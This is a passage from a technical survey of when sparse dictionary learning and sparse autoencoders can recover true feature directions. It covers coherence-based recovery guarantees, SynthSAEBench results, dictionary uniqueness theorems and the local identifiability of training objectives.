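for constants A and c. With high probability, the squared reconstruction error is then within a factor of order log N of what least squares would achieve if someone revealed the support. If every active weight also exceeds 8σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, the Lasso finds exactly the right support and signs. For N = 16,384 this threshold is about 35σ, or 1.3 times the typical length of a noise vector in 768 dimensions. The worst-case condition for OMP required a factor of 4 at μ = 0.1 and k = 3.

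Their proof shows that the irrepresentable condition usually holds. At the benchmark's size, it holds for an estimated 95% of supports, so on noiseless data with the dictionary known, a Lasso with a small enough penalty recovers the full support of about 95% of points with 34 active atoms. The condition requires that, for every inactive atom aⱼ, the 34 entries of D_S⁺aⱼ, multiplied by the signs of the active coefficients, sum to less than 1 in absolute value. For a random inactive atom, this sum has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The exact recovery condition is stricter because it adds the absolute values of the entries. These add up to about 1 on average, so roughly half of the inactive atoms violate it. For nearly every support, the Lasso would therefore fail under some other choice of signs.

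These percentages come from treating the cosines as normal variables. The published theorems don't guarantee anything close to them at this size, because their constants are too large. Tropp's proof gives C a value of about 12, so even a dictionary at the Welch bound gets a nontrivial guarantee only up to k = 3, fewer than the 14 that the worst-case bound allows. Tropp notes that the gain appears only when the dimension is quite large. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) gives a version of the random-support theorem with explicit constants. It requires μ ≤ 1/(240 log N), about 0.0004, which is 80 times smaller than the Welch bound for the benchmark's shape, and its limit on k is below one atom. The theorems do establish the rate at which the possible k grows with d.

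These guarantees also cannot hold for every code. Candès and Plan give a counterexample using a dictionary of 256 spikes and 255 sinusoids, whose coherence is only 0.088. A constant signal has a code with 24 active atoms, made of evenly spaced spikes and sinusoids at matching frequencies, but the Lasso returns all 256 spikes instead. A random support is extremely unlikely to have this regular pattern.

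The limit on coherence cannot be dropped either. Tropp's example is a dictionary that lists an orthonormal basis twice. In 768 dimensions, 34 atoms chosen at random from it include both copies of some basis vector about 31% of the time, and then no method can determine how the weight is divided between the two copies.

### Guarantees for every code at once

We can also consider all supports of a random dictionary together, as restricted isometry requires. A typical set of k random atoms has a Gram block with eigenvalues between about (1 − √(k/d))² and (1 + √(k/d))². For k = 34, they lie between about 0.62 and 1.46, so least squares on a known support magnifies the squared noise by a factor of at most about 1.6.

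The chance that a particular set of k columns strays far from this range falls exponentially in d. The logarithm of the number of such sets is only about k log(eN/k), so the chances of failure over all sets add up to a small total as long as k log(N/k) is below a constant times d. This shows that random matrices satisfy restricted isometry for k up to order d/log(N/d). When a randomly drawn dictionary has this property, L1 minimization recovers every sufficiently sparse code, including those whose support an adversary picked after seeing the dictionary.

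For a dictionary of the benchmark's shape, d/log(N/d) is about 250 and √d is about 28, but the constant again matters. The standard tail bound for Gaussian matrices, applied to all of the roughly 10¹⁰⁵ sets of 34 atoms, gives a lower limit of about zero for the smallest eigenvalue, so it cannot even show that all the sets are well conditioned. Comparing two codes with 34 atoms each would require controlling sets of 68. Without noise, codes with up to 384 active atoms are unique, since a random dictionary of this shape has spark 769 with probability 1. The only difficulty is proving that an efficient and stable method finds the code for every support.

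The required width also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in k to recover every combination of k active features, whereas sparse optimization needs a width linear in k, up to a logarithmic factor. Here k² is 1,156, which exceeds the width of 768. A one-step encoder can still do well on most combinations, but not all.

### What SynthSAEBench contains and how autoencoders score

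Most of the effort in SynthSAEBench went into the codes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of the atoms in 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and a child's weight scales with its parent's. The remaining 5,504 atoms are outside the trees. Base activation rates fall from 0.4 for the most common atom to 0.0005 for the rarest, and activations are weakly and randomly correlated across the whole dictionary.

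None of this structure affects the atoms' directions, so any atoms that are active together point in random directions. The estimates above therefore still hold for the benchmark's correlated supports, although the theorems assume supports chosen uniformly at random.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 learned atoms, on 200 million points. They treated each learned atom as a detector for the planted atom it matched best and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the true activity of the 4,096 most common atoms averaged 0.974. Like the SAEs, it uses one direction and one cutoff per atom, so the geometry allows considerably better one-step detection than the SAEs achieved. The SAEs had to find the directions without labels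 and had room for only a quarter of the planted atoms.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 35 SAEs trained on the same benchmark did not fully recover the dictionary, with average matched cosines between 0.56 and 0.79. So the setting is easy mainly in the sense that the codes are easy to recover once the dictionary is known.

When the true dictionary is known, matching pursuit reduces interference by removing one atom at a time. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with matching pursuit as the encoder, these SAEs reconstructed the data best and recovered the atoms poorly. They then lowered the dimension from 1,536 to 256, which raises the interference from 0.15 to 0.36 by the formula √(k/d). The matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance as the dimension fell, but their detection and matching scores dropped. This is probably because a flexible encoder can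 reconstruct the data well using wrong atoms that overlap with the right ones.

### What random planting assumes

Random directions almost never form clusters. In 768 dimensions, the probability that any of the 134 million pairs has an absolute cosine above 0.5 is around 10⁻⁴¹. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of the language model Gemma-2-2b. That comparison assumes that the model's features also point in random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not model more complex feature geometry, and present the benchmark as a minimum test that a good SAE should pass.

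Random planting also makes the spectrum nearly flat. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix lie between about 13 and 32, with an average of 21, so the atoms are spread fairly evenly across directions. If they shared a common direction, their overlaps would have the same sign and stop cancelling. For example, in a dictionary where every pair of atoms has cosine 0.1, a point with 34 active atoms of weight 1 gives each inactive atom a score of 3.4 and each active atom a score of 4.3. A cutoff between those scores works for that point, but a point with 45 active atoms gives its inactive atoms a score of 4.5, so no fixed cutoff works for both points.

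The remaining assumption is that an atom's direction is unrelated to which other atoms are active with it. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. In a dictionary with many close pairs, a support drawn at random will very probably include some of them and be badly conditioned. Schnass instead draws supports in which no two atoms overlap by more than a chosen limit. If the limit is low enough and the spectrum is fairly flat, these supports are well conditioned with high probability up to an expected size of order d/log N, however close the excluded pairs are.

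A dictionary with high coherence could still have stable codes if similar atoms exclude each other, as siblings do in the benchmark's trees. But if similar atoms tend to be active together, the active set is a cluster, and the average over random supports does not describe it. Even when similar atoms exclude each other, stability is not enough to identify the support. An inactive sibling at cosine 0.9 to an active atom scores about 0.9 before any other interference, and Schnass's theorem covers only the conditioning of the active atoms, not their confusion with inactive ones.

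## When the data allow only one dictionary

All the guarantees so far assume a known dictionary, which someone training an SAE does not have. Noiseless data can identify the dictionary under mild conditions. Every set of 2k atoms must be linearly independent, and the samples must combine the atoms in enough different ways. Neither condition limits coherence, so exact data can determine two atoms that are almost parallel. With noisy data, the closer two atoms are to parallel, the less noise is needed to hide the difference between them.

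### Isolating atoms by intersecting subspaces

Later uniqueness theorems build on an argument by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries, and a practical way to retrieve them*. For example, when k = 2, every data point lies in a plane spanned by two atoms. Any two points share some plane through the origin, so a pair can't show whether its points use the same atoms. But three points are unlikely to lie in one such plane unless they use the same two atoms. Checking all triples therefore groups the samples by support before any atom is known.

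The atoms can then be found by intersecting the planes. The plane spanned by a₁ and a₂ meets the plane spanned by a₁ and a₃ in a line in the direction of a₁. Planes with no atom in common meet only at the origin.

For larger k, samples with the same support lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and k + 1 of them are enough to reveal it. The intersection step rests on the identity

span(D_S) ∩ span(D_S′) = span(D_{S∩S′})

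for any two supports S and S′ of size k. A point in both subspaces has one code supported on S and another on S′. If no 2k atoms are linearly dependent (equivalently, if the spark exceeds 2k), the two codes are equal, so only atoms in both supports can be active. Repeated intersection eventually isolates single atoms.

The theorem requires k + 1 samples from every possible support, with weights varied enough for them to span all k dimensions. It also requires that no k + 1 samples with different supports lie in a common k-dimensional subspace. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that this last requirement comes close to assuming uniqueness. But Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that it fails with probability zero when the weights are independent and uniformly distributed.

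The number of samples is a more serious problem. The theorem requires (k + 1)B samples, where B is the number of ways to choose a support of k atoms from N. For a dictionary of SynthSAEBench's size with k = 34, this is about 10¹⁰⁶ samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their SAEs on 2 × 10⁸ samples.

### Weaker assumptions and fewer supports

The 2006 theorem compares the true dictionary only with alternatives that also have no 2k linearly dependent atoms and whose codes are just as varied. These conditions are hard to check for a trained SAE. Hillar and Sommer drop these conditions on the alternative, which may be any dictionary of N atoms that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes.

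Their proof is a counting argument. If kB samples share one true support, at least k of them also share a support in the rival dictionary's codes, because only B supports are possible. If the weights are in general position, those k samples span the whole true subspace, so the rival's k atoms must span it too. Repeating this for every support matches the subspaces of the two dictionaries, and intersecting the subspaces matches the atoms. This takes kB² samples in total, and the same codes work for every dictionary in which any 2k atoms are linearly independent. If the dictionary is fixed before the weights are drawn at random, (k + 1)B samples suffice with probability one.

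Hillar and Sommer also treat supports drawn at random, and state that (k + 1)B/β samples give a unique dictionary with probability at least 1 − β. That number is too small. With k = 1, N = 16,384 and β = 1/4, it comes to 131,072 samples, which on average miss five or six atoms, so the chance of success is below 1% rather than at least 75%. It takes about B ln B draws to see each of the B equally likely supports at least once.

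Not every support has to occur. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) requires only a collection of supports in which every atom appears equally often and the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common. One such collection consists of the N runs of k consecutive atoms when the atoms are arranged in a circle. When N = k², the rows and columns of a square grid also work, because a row and a column share exactly one atom. For 16,384 atoms and k = 128, the grid uses 256 of the more than 10³²⁰ possible supports.

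Their proof still uses the counting argument, so it requires more than (k − 1)B samples on each of these supports, which is probably far more than necessary. In simulations with the circular arrangement, Garfinkle (2020, *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*) found that recovery was nearly certain with far fewer samples.

The theorem also covers a learned dictionary that is too large. If each true atom appears in r of the supports and the learned dictionary has s surplus atoms, it still contains at least N − (r − 1)s of the true atoms, as long as s is less than N/(r − 1). In the grid, r = 2, so at most one true atom is missing for each surplus atom.

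Much smaller samples suffice when the atoms are linearly independent, which requires N ≤ d. Cohen and Gillis work with the N hyperplanes that each leave out one atom. A data point with k active atoms lies in at least N − k of them. Suppose that n samples lie in one true hyperplane, with any N − 1 of them independent, and that a rival dictionary does not have this hyperplane. Each of the rival's N hyperplanes can then contain at most N − 2 of the samples, since N − 1 would determine it. But every sample must lie in at least N − k rival hyperplanes, so

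n(N − k) ≤ N(N − 2).

If the number of samples exceeds this limit, every valid dictionary must include the hyperplane. Fixing all N hyperplanes also fixes the atoms, because each atom lies where N − 1 of the hyperplanes meet.

For 768 independent atoms and k = 34, the condition requires 802 samples in each hyperplane. Each sample counts towards at least 734 hyperplanes, so the smallest set that could meet the condition has about 840 samples. The 2006 theorem would require about 10⁶¹ samples.

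Whether the data allow only one dictionary depends on where the samples lie as well as how many there are. Cohen and Gillis construct nine points in three dimensions, three on each of three planes, that two different dictionaries can represent with two active atoms per point. This counterexample refutes an earlier theorem by other researchers. If the nine points are instead split four, three and two among the planes, only one dictionary is possible. They leave the extension to overcomplete dictionaries open.

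### Exact uniqueness and stability under noise

Atoms can be close together and still be linearly independent. If d ≥ 2k, any 2k atoms are linearly independent in almost every dictionary. This holds even for atoms drawn from tight clusters, provided that each atom varies slightly in every direction, independently of the others. In 768 dimensions, enough noiseless data would then determine the dictionary for any k up to 384, even if neighbouring atoms had cosines of 0.99.

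Stability is another matter, and Bruckstein and colleagues still listed it among the open questions of dictionary learning. Garfinkle and Hillar later proved a bound. Suppose that a rival dictionary of the same size reproduces every clean data point Dz to within ε. Then, after reordering and rescaling, each of its atoms lies within C₁ε of a true atom, provided that

ε < L₂/C₁.

For unit-length atoms, L₂ is half the distance between the two closest atoms, with signs chosen to bring them as close as possible. This equals √((1 − μ)/2). The constant C₁ depends on the weights and on the angles between the subspaces.

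In the simplest case, each sample has one active atom with weight 1. Then C₁ = 1, and ε must stay below half the distance between the closest atoms. This limit is exact, because another dictionary could replace those two atoms with a single atom in the direction of their midpoint and fit both with an error of half the distance between them.

Noise half as long as the merged atom's error can hide that error if the noise points in the worst direction, from the true point toward the merged atom's best fit. The noisy point is then equally far from both. If both original atoms are active, with weights z₁ and z₂, the error is |z₁ − z₂|/2 times the distance between those atoms.

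| | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the atoms | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Error of the merged atom, one atom active with weight 1 | 0.22 | 0.071 |
| Length of noise that can hide this error | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| Error of the merged atom, both active with weights 1 and 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Length of noise that can hide this error | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Error of the merged atom, both active with equal weights | 0 | 0 |

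Random noise does much less damage, because little of it points along the line between the two atoms. In 768 dimensions, a random noise vector as long as the signal has a standard deviation of about 0.036 in any one direction. Half the distance between two atoms with cosine similarity 0.9 is 6.2 times that, so someone who knew both atoms could practically always tell which one was active. At cosine similarity 0.99, half the distance is only about twice the standard deviation, and one sample in 40 would look closer to the wrong atom. Garfinkle and Hillar also expect random noise to be less harmful than their worst case, but their theorem does not prove this.

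Two atoms that are close together can also make a third harder to locate when the data are noisy. Suppose a₁ is perpendicular to two close atoms, a₂ and a₃, and we locate it by intersecting the plane of a₁ and a₂ with the plane of a₁ and a₃. The angle between these planes equals the angle between a₂ and a₃. If noise tilts one plane by a small angle, the line where the planes meet can move by 2.3 times that angle when the cosine between a₂ and a₃ is 0.9, and by 7.1 times when it is 0.99. Samples that combine a₁ with atoms less similar to each other give planes that cross at wider angles and locate a₁ more accurately, so varied supports help with noise as well as uniqueness.

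### When atoms rarely appear apart

Two atoms that are always active together cannot be identified, even from noiseless data. If the ratio of their weights varies, the data determine the plane the atoms span but not the atoms themselves. Any two directions in that plane with all the samples between them can reproduce the data, even if the weights must be nonnegative. These directions can be perpendicular, so a pair of atoms with cosine 0.99 and a pair with cosine 0 can produce the same data.

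Samples in which only one of the atoms is active restore exact uniqueness, but they may hardly affect a training objective based on average error. Suppose that 90% of the samples containing either atom have both with weight 1, and 10% have just one. If the cosine between the atoms is 0.99, a single merged atom accounts for 99.99% of the squared length of these samples. If the cosine is 0.9, it accounts for 99.86%. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the data almost perfectly with one atom where the true dictionary has two.

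### Rigidity and undersized dictionaries

The theorems above mostly compare dictionaries with the same N and k, although nobody knows either number for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let both vary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that a model's activations follow the sparse model exactly, with nonnegative weights, and that every set of k atoms occurs with richly varied weights.

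Their rigidity theorem then shows that no other dictionary, whatever its size, can describe every input with fewer than k active atoms. A dictionary with fewer than N atoms must use at least 2k of them on some input, so having even one fewer atom at least doubles the length of the longest description.

To prove this, Peng and colleagues link each true atom to the rival atoms needed to write it. If the rival dictionary always uses fewer than 2k atoms, any group of true atoms is linked to at least as many rival atoms as there are atoms in the group. Hall's theorem, a classical result about matchings, then implies that each true atom can be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller.

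In practice, an SAE is probably too small to hold every atom and fits the data only approximately. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, addresses this case. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the m most common. Consider a learned dictionary with m atoms and the correct k, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers both the direction and the activity of every atom with

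pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

to any fixed accuracy short of perfect, where C does not depend on m or N. The theorem assumes that exactly k atoms are active on each input and that the density of their weights has upper and lower bounds. It also requires variety in co-occurrence: for every pair of atoms, when one is active, the other must be inactive with at least some fixed probability.

The guaranteed set can be small. If pᵢ falls off as i^(−α) with α above 1, the theorem guarantees on the order of m^(1−1/α) atoms. For α = 2 and m = 16,384, that is about 128 atoms, up to a constant. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations and think their bound is loose.

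Both theorems limit coherence indirectly. They assume only the lower half of restricted isometry, which means D may not shrink any code with up to 2k active atoms below a fixed fraction γ of its length. If two atoms have cosine c, γ can be at most √(1 − c), which is 0.32 at cosine 0.9 and 0.1 at cosine 0.99. Clusters can also meet the condition, since ten atoms with pairwise cosine 0.9 allow the same γ as a single such pair. However, the theorems also require the rival or learned dictionary to meet this condition, which ordinary SAE training does not enforce.

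Overlap also raises the constant C. Suppose the learned dictionary is one atom short and all active weights are about 1. Merging two atoms that each appear alone on a fraction p of inputs adds about (1 − c)p to the average squared error, while leaving out an unrelated atom that appears on a fraction q adds about q. At cosine 0.99, merging adds less error unless the unrelated atom is more than 100 times rarer than each atom in the pair. For the theorem to guarantee that the learned dictionary separates the pair, C must be at least about 10 at cosine 0.9 and 100 at cosine 0.99. A cosine score alone would not reveal the merger, because the merged atom has a cosine of at least 0.97 with both originals. Comparing when the atoms are active would reveal it, because the merged atom has an F1 of only about 2/3 with each original.

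Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the baseline, the share was usually zero and never above 15%. These results fit the theory, but they do not show that the shared directions are true atoms, since two SAEs could learn the same mixture of atoms.

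A third theorem covers hierarchies, where a child atom is active only when its parent is. It guarantees recovery of when each atom is active, but not of its direction. For a parent a₁ and child a₂, and any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The right side uses the same number of atoms on the same inputs, with nonnegative weights. If the parent and child have cosine 0.9, setting λ = 0.9 makes them perpendicular. The data therefore do not determine how much a child overlaps with its parent.

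When a learned dictionary is too small, its atoms can overlap even if the true atoms don't. Peng and colleagues consider a parent atom with two children and a learned dictionary of only two atoms. The best choice is one atom for the parent plus the first child and another for the parent plus the second. If the three true atoms are perpendicular and contribute equally, the cosine between the two learned atoms is 0.5.

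## When the true dictionary is an optimum of the training objective

Even when the data determine the dictionary uniquely, training may find a different one. Training minimizes an objective, usually a mix of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and the dictionary that generated the data may not minimize that objective.

The most studied objective requires an exact fit and measures only sparsity. For a candidate dictionary D with atoms of length one, it is

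L(D) = average over data points x of min ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x.

The true dictionary is locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of L, meaning that no small change to the atoms lowers the average. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) derived the first conditions for this. Because L is not convex, local identifiability does not rule out lower minima elsewhere. It also does not determine how close to the true dictionary training has to start in order to recover it.

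### How tilting an atom changes the objective

A square dictionary, with N = d linearly independent atoms, is the easiest case because each data point has only one code. Suppose that a₁ and a₂ have cosine c > 0, that all other pairs are perpendicular, and that the weights have random signs. Tilt a₁ away from a₂ by a small amount t, and call the result a₁′. Then

a₁ ≈ (1 − tc)a₁′ + t a₂.

A point that used a₁ with weight z₁ needs tc|z₁| less weight on the tilted atom, but its weight on a₂ changes by tz₁. If a₂ was inactive, this adds t|z₁| to the sum. If a₂ was active, the change is equally likely to increase or decrease the size of its weight, so the average effect on the sum is zero. Let p be the fraction of points containing a₁ in which a₂ is also active. The average change in the sum is proportional to 1 − p − c, so the tilt lowers the objective if c > 1 − p.

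When each point uses k atoms drawn at random from N, p is (k − 1)/(N − 1). For 768 atoms and k = 34, the limit on c is 0.957, so the true dictionary remains a local minimum even if one pair has cosine 0.95.

Gribonval and Schnass found roughly the same boundary in simulations with two atoms in a plane. In the example they plotted, the only minima were the true dictionary and its reordered copy. Their theorem for larger bases has a much stricter condition. It assumes that each atom is active independently with probability p, and requires that the square root of the sum of each atom's squared overlaps with the other N − 1 atoms be below 1 − p. If 768 atoms all overlap equally, their pairwise cosine must be below 0.036, however sparse the codes are.

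### The nearly exact condition for square dictionaries

Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, closed most of this gap. They assume a square dictionary, no noise, supports of k atoms chosen uniformly at random, and independent Gaussian weights. Let gⱼ be the list of inner products between aⱼ and the other N − 1 atoms. For a list w of N − 1 numbers, define

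‖w‖₍ₖ₎ = Σ ‖w_S‖ / C(N − 2, k − 1),

where the sum runs over all sets S of k positions, ‖w_S‖ is the ordinary length of the entries in S, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The corresponding dual norm is

‖g‖₍ₖ₎* = max ⟨g, w⟩ / ‖w‖₍ₖ₎ over all nonzero w.

With unlimited data, the true dictionary is a local minimum if

‖gⱼ‖₍ₖ₎* < 1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1) for every atom aⱼ.

If the inequality is reversed for any atom, the true dictionary is not a local minimum. Only the case of exact equality is undecided, so Wu and Yu call the condition "almost necessary".

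The entries of w describe how far each other atom tilts away from aⱼ. The numerator ⟨g, w⟩ measures how much the tilt reduces the weight on those atoms, and the denominator measures how much weight the tilt adds to aⱼ when aⱼ was inactive. That added weight is the size of a sum of Gaussian terms with random signs, so its average is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares.

The calculation is short when all pairs have the same cosine μ > 0. Tilt every other atom away from aⱼ by t, and measure weights in units of their average absolute value. If aⱼ is inactive, the k active atoms save tkμ in total, while aⱼ picks up only t√k on average because the k contributions partly cancel. If aⱼ is active, the other k − 1 active atoms save t(k − 1)μ, and the change in aⱼ's own weight averages to zero. Averaging over supports, the tilt raises the objective exactly when

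√k μ < 1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1).

Wu and Yu show that this is the full boundary for such a dictionary, so no other small change sets a tighter limit. They tested it with ten atoms by starting an optimizer at the true dictionary and checking whether it stayed there. The results matched the predicted boundary well.

For any square dictionary, the dual norm is at most μ₂(k), the root-sum-of-squares overlap that also governs the one-step decoder. Since μ₂(k) ≤ √k μ, the inequality above is sufficient for any square dictionary with coherence μ. When k is a small fraction of N, the inequality allows k up to about 1/μ². The equal-cosine dictionary shows that no condition based on coherence alone can allow k of higher order than 1/μ².

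Many dictionaries do better than their coherence suggests. Applying the theorem to 768 atoms in 768 dimensions gives these limits:

| Dictionary | Largest k at which it is a local minimum |
|---|---|
| Every pair at cosine 0.2 | 23 |
| Every pair at cosine 0.9 | 1 |
| Ten atoms at cosine 0.9 with each other, all others perpendicular | 25 |
| One pair at cosine 0.9, all others perpendicular | 77 |

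The cluster of ten survives at k = 25 because a random support rarely includes more than one or two of its atoms. If these atoms tended to be active together, the limit would be different, and the theorem does not cover that case.

The boundary is nearly the same with finitely many samples. Wu and Yu's bound on the number of samples grows as N² log N/k in the worst case, with a large constant.

### Overcomplete dictionaries and the 1/μ scaling

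When a dictionary has more atoms than the data has dimensions, each data point has many codes, and a small change to the dictionary can make L1 minimization switch from one code to another. A proof has to control these switches as well as the tilts of the atoms.

Geng, Wang and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning*, gave the first local result for this case. They also assume noiseless data, random supports and Gaussian weights. The true dictionary and codes are together a local minimum, with high probability, if

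k ≤ min(C₁/μ, C₂N)

and the number of samples exceeds the order of N³k. They do not give values for C₁ and C₂. For a dictionary of SynthSAEBench's size with k = 34, N³k is about 10¹⁴, although their own simulations recovered smaller dictionaries from only 5N log N samples.

In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) replaced the exact fit with the Lasso objective, which allows noise and some outliers. In their proof, they first assume that the Lasso finds the correct signs for every data point, which gives the objective an explicit formula. They then show that this formula is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the true dictionary than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere.

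The 1/μ scaling comes from the assumption about signs. Gribonval and colleagues require μ₁(k) ≤ 1/4 so that this assumption holds for every support and every dictionary near the true one. The worst-case sum μ₁(k) can reach kμ, so knowing μ alone guarantees the condition only when k ≤ 1/(4μ). Wu and Yu avoid this step because each signal has only one code in a square dictionary. They need only the average effect of a tilt, in which random signs cancel.

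Gribonval and colleagues also need the weights to satisfy a further inequality, and this turns out to be much more restrictive. For two orthonormal bases it becomes approximately

E[z²] / (M E|z|) > 143k / (√d (1 − 2μ₁(k))),

where z is an active weight and M is the greatest possible length of the code. The left side is never above 1, so k must be below √d/143 even for the most favourable weights. Since two orthonormal bases have a coherence of at least 1/√d, the theorem says nothing about them in fewer than about 21,000 dimensions.

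The following table compares the limits on k at two levels of coherence. The last row uses N = 768.

| Setting | Limit on k | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcomplete, no noise | C₁/μ, with C₁ unspecified | 5C₁ | 1.1C₁ |
| Overcomplete, Lasso objective, first condition only | 1/(4μ) | 1 | none |
| Two orthonormal bases, Lasso objective, all conditions | 1/(4μ), if d is large enough | 1, if d is above about 57,000 | none |
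| Square, no noise | about 1/μ² | 23 | 1 |

The two scalings differ greatly at μ = 0.2, where 1/μ is 5 and 1/μ² is 25, but only slightly at μ = 0.9, where they are 1.1 and 1.2. A better exponent would therefore hardly help a dictionary with close pairs. Such a dictionary would need a condition that depends on more than the closest pair, as Wu and Yu's dual norm does.

Wu and Yu conjecture that the 1/μ² scaling also holds for L1 minimization with overcomplete dictionaries. They report that Schnass proved it in 2015 for a different objective, response maximization, which rewards large inner products between each data point and its k best-matching atoms. That result guarantees a local optimum near the true dictionary, but for exact recovery with the same objective, Gribonval and colleagues list only order 1/μ in their table of earlier work. They also suggest that a proof based on restricted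 isometry might allow much larger k. This seems plausible because the Lasso finds the right signs for most random supports even when k is well beyond the worst-case limit, but a proof would have to bound the effect of the supports where it fails.

Some later work changes the objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Hu and Huang that gives global identifiability for a new formulation based on matrix volume. A 2020 paper by Wang, Wu and Yu uses L1 minimization with square dictionaries.

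With noise, the Lasso's local minimum generally lies near the true dictionary, not exactly on it. Gribonval and colleagues prove a bound on the distance that is proportional to the penalty λ, which must exceed a level set by the noise. An orthonormal dictionary is an exception, because it is itself a local minimum when there is enough data and the noise is modest.

### Limiting the number of atoms instead of penalizing weights

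K-SVD, an algorithm by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, minimizes the squared reconstruction error using at most k atoms per data point, with no L1 penalty. It alternates between finding codes and updating the atoms one by one. A TopK autoencoder has much the same objective, but its encoder must choose the atoms in one step.

If every point has at most k active atoms and no noise, the true dictionary has zero error and is a global minimum. Schnass (2013), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, studies data that are only roughly sparse, and begins with a case where the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. The atoms are perpendicular, each point has two active atoms with weights of equal size, and the objective allows only one. Tilting a₁ slightly towards a₂ improves the fit to points along a₁ + a₂. Every other point that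 used a₁ can switch to its other active atom, which fits equally well. The error therefore falls, so setting k below the true sparsity can mix atoms even when the coherence is zero.

To prevent this, Schnass requires a clear drop in size after the k largest weights. Let c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … be the absolute weights in order, assigned to atoms at random with random signs. For a tight frame, the true dictionary is a local minimum if kμ < 1/2 and

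cₖ > [(1 − kμ)cₖ₊₁ + 4μ(cₖ₊₂ + cₖ₊₃ + …)] / (1 − 2kμ).

At μ = 0.2 and k = 2, the second-largest weight must exceed three times the third plus four times the sum of all the rest. At μ = 0.9, the condition fails even for k = 1.

The tight-frame assumption matters when atoms form clusters. Schnass shows that for k = 1, when the smaller weights are not all zero, the true dictionary can be a local minimum only if every atom is an eigenvector of DDᵀ. A cluster of ten atoms with pairwise cosine 0.9, perpendicular to all other atoms, violates this condition. DDᵀ has eigenvalue 9.1 along the cluster's common direction and 0.1 along the directions that distinguish its members, and each atom has a component in both. The small weights pull each atom towards the common direction, so the cluster's atoms are closer together at the optimum than in the true dictionary.

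### What any optimum must satisfy

Dorrell derives conditions that the atoms and codes of any optimum must meet, without assuming a true dictionary. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus 2λ times the sum of the weights. As in most SAEs, the offset is learned and the weights are nonnegative.

Nonnegative weights change the effect of overlap, because contributions no longer cancel at random. If all active weights equal 1 in the earlier example with two overlapping atoms, tilting the atoms apart always increases the sum of absolute weights. Tilting a₁ towards a₂ decreases it only if p > (1 + c)/2. At cosine 0.9, the pair is therefore stable unless one atom is active in more than 95% of the points containing the other.

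Dorrell's condition for a whole dictionary has a similar form. Let z̄ⱼ be the average weight of atom j over all data. For each point where atom i is inactive, list the values zⱼ/z̄ⱼ − 1 for all j. At an optimum, the list of negated cosines, −⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for all j, must be a weighted average of these lists. For any pair of atoms, this implies

min zⱼ/z̄ⱼ ≤ 1 − ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ ≤ max zⱼ/z̄ⱼ,

with the minimum and maximum taken over points where atom i is inactive.

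At cosine 0.9, the middle term is 0.1, so while atom i is inactive, the weight of atom j must sometimes be at most a tenth of its average and sometimes at least a tenth. If the two atoms are never inactive together and atom j always has a substantial weight when active, the first requirement fails and the optimum mixes them. The second requirement fails if atom j never appears without atom i, so the optimum cannot keep both a parent and its child at any cosine below 1. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on synthetic data and found substantial mixing only where the condition predicted it.

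Atoms that exclude each other pass easily. If atom j is active on a fraction qⱼ of points, at most one atom is active at a time and sometimes none is, the condition becomes

Σ qⱼ(1 − ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) ≤ 1 for every i, summing over j ≠ i.

For ten atoms at cosine 0.9, each active on 5% of points, the sum is 0.045. Positive overlap makes the sum smaller, so the condition places no upper limit on how close such atoms can be. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only small changes to an existing solution, and a different arrangement of atoms may still have a lower loss.

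Dorrell also tested an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed code, French or German text, or activations from distant layers. The test can therefore detect a dictionary that does not suit its data, but any optimum would pass it, so passing is not evidence that the atoms are the true ones.

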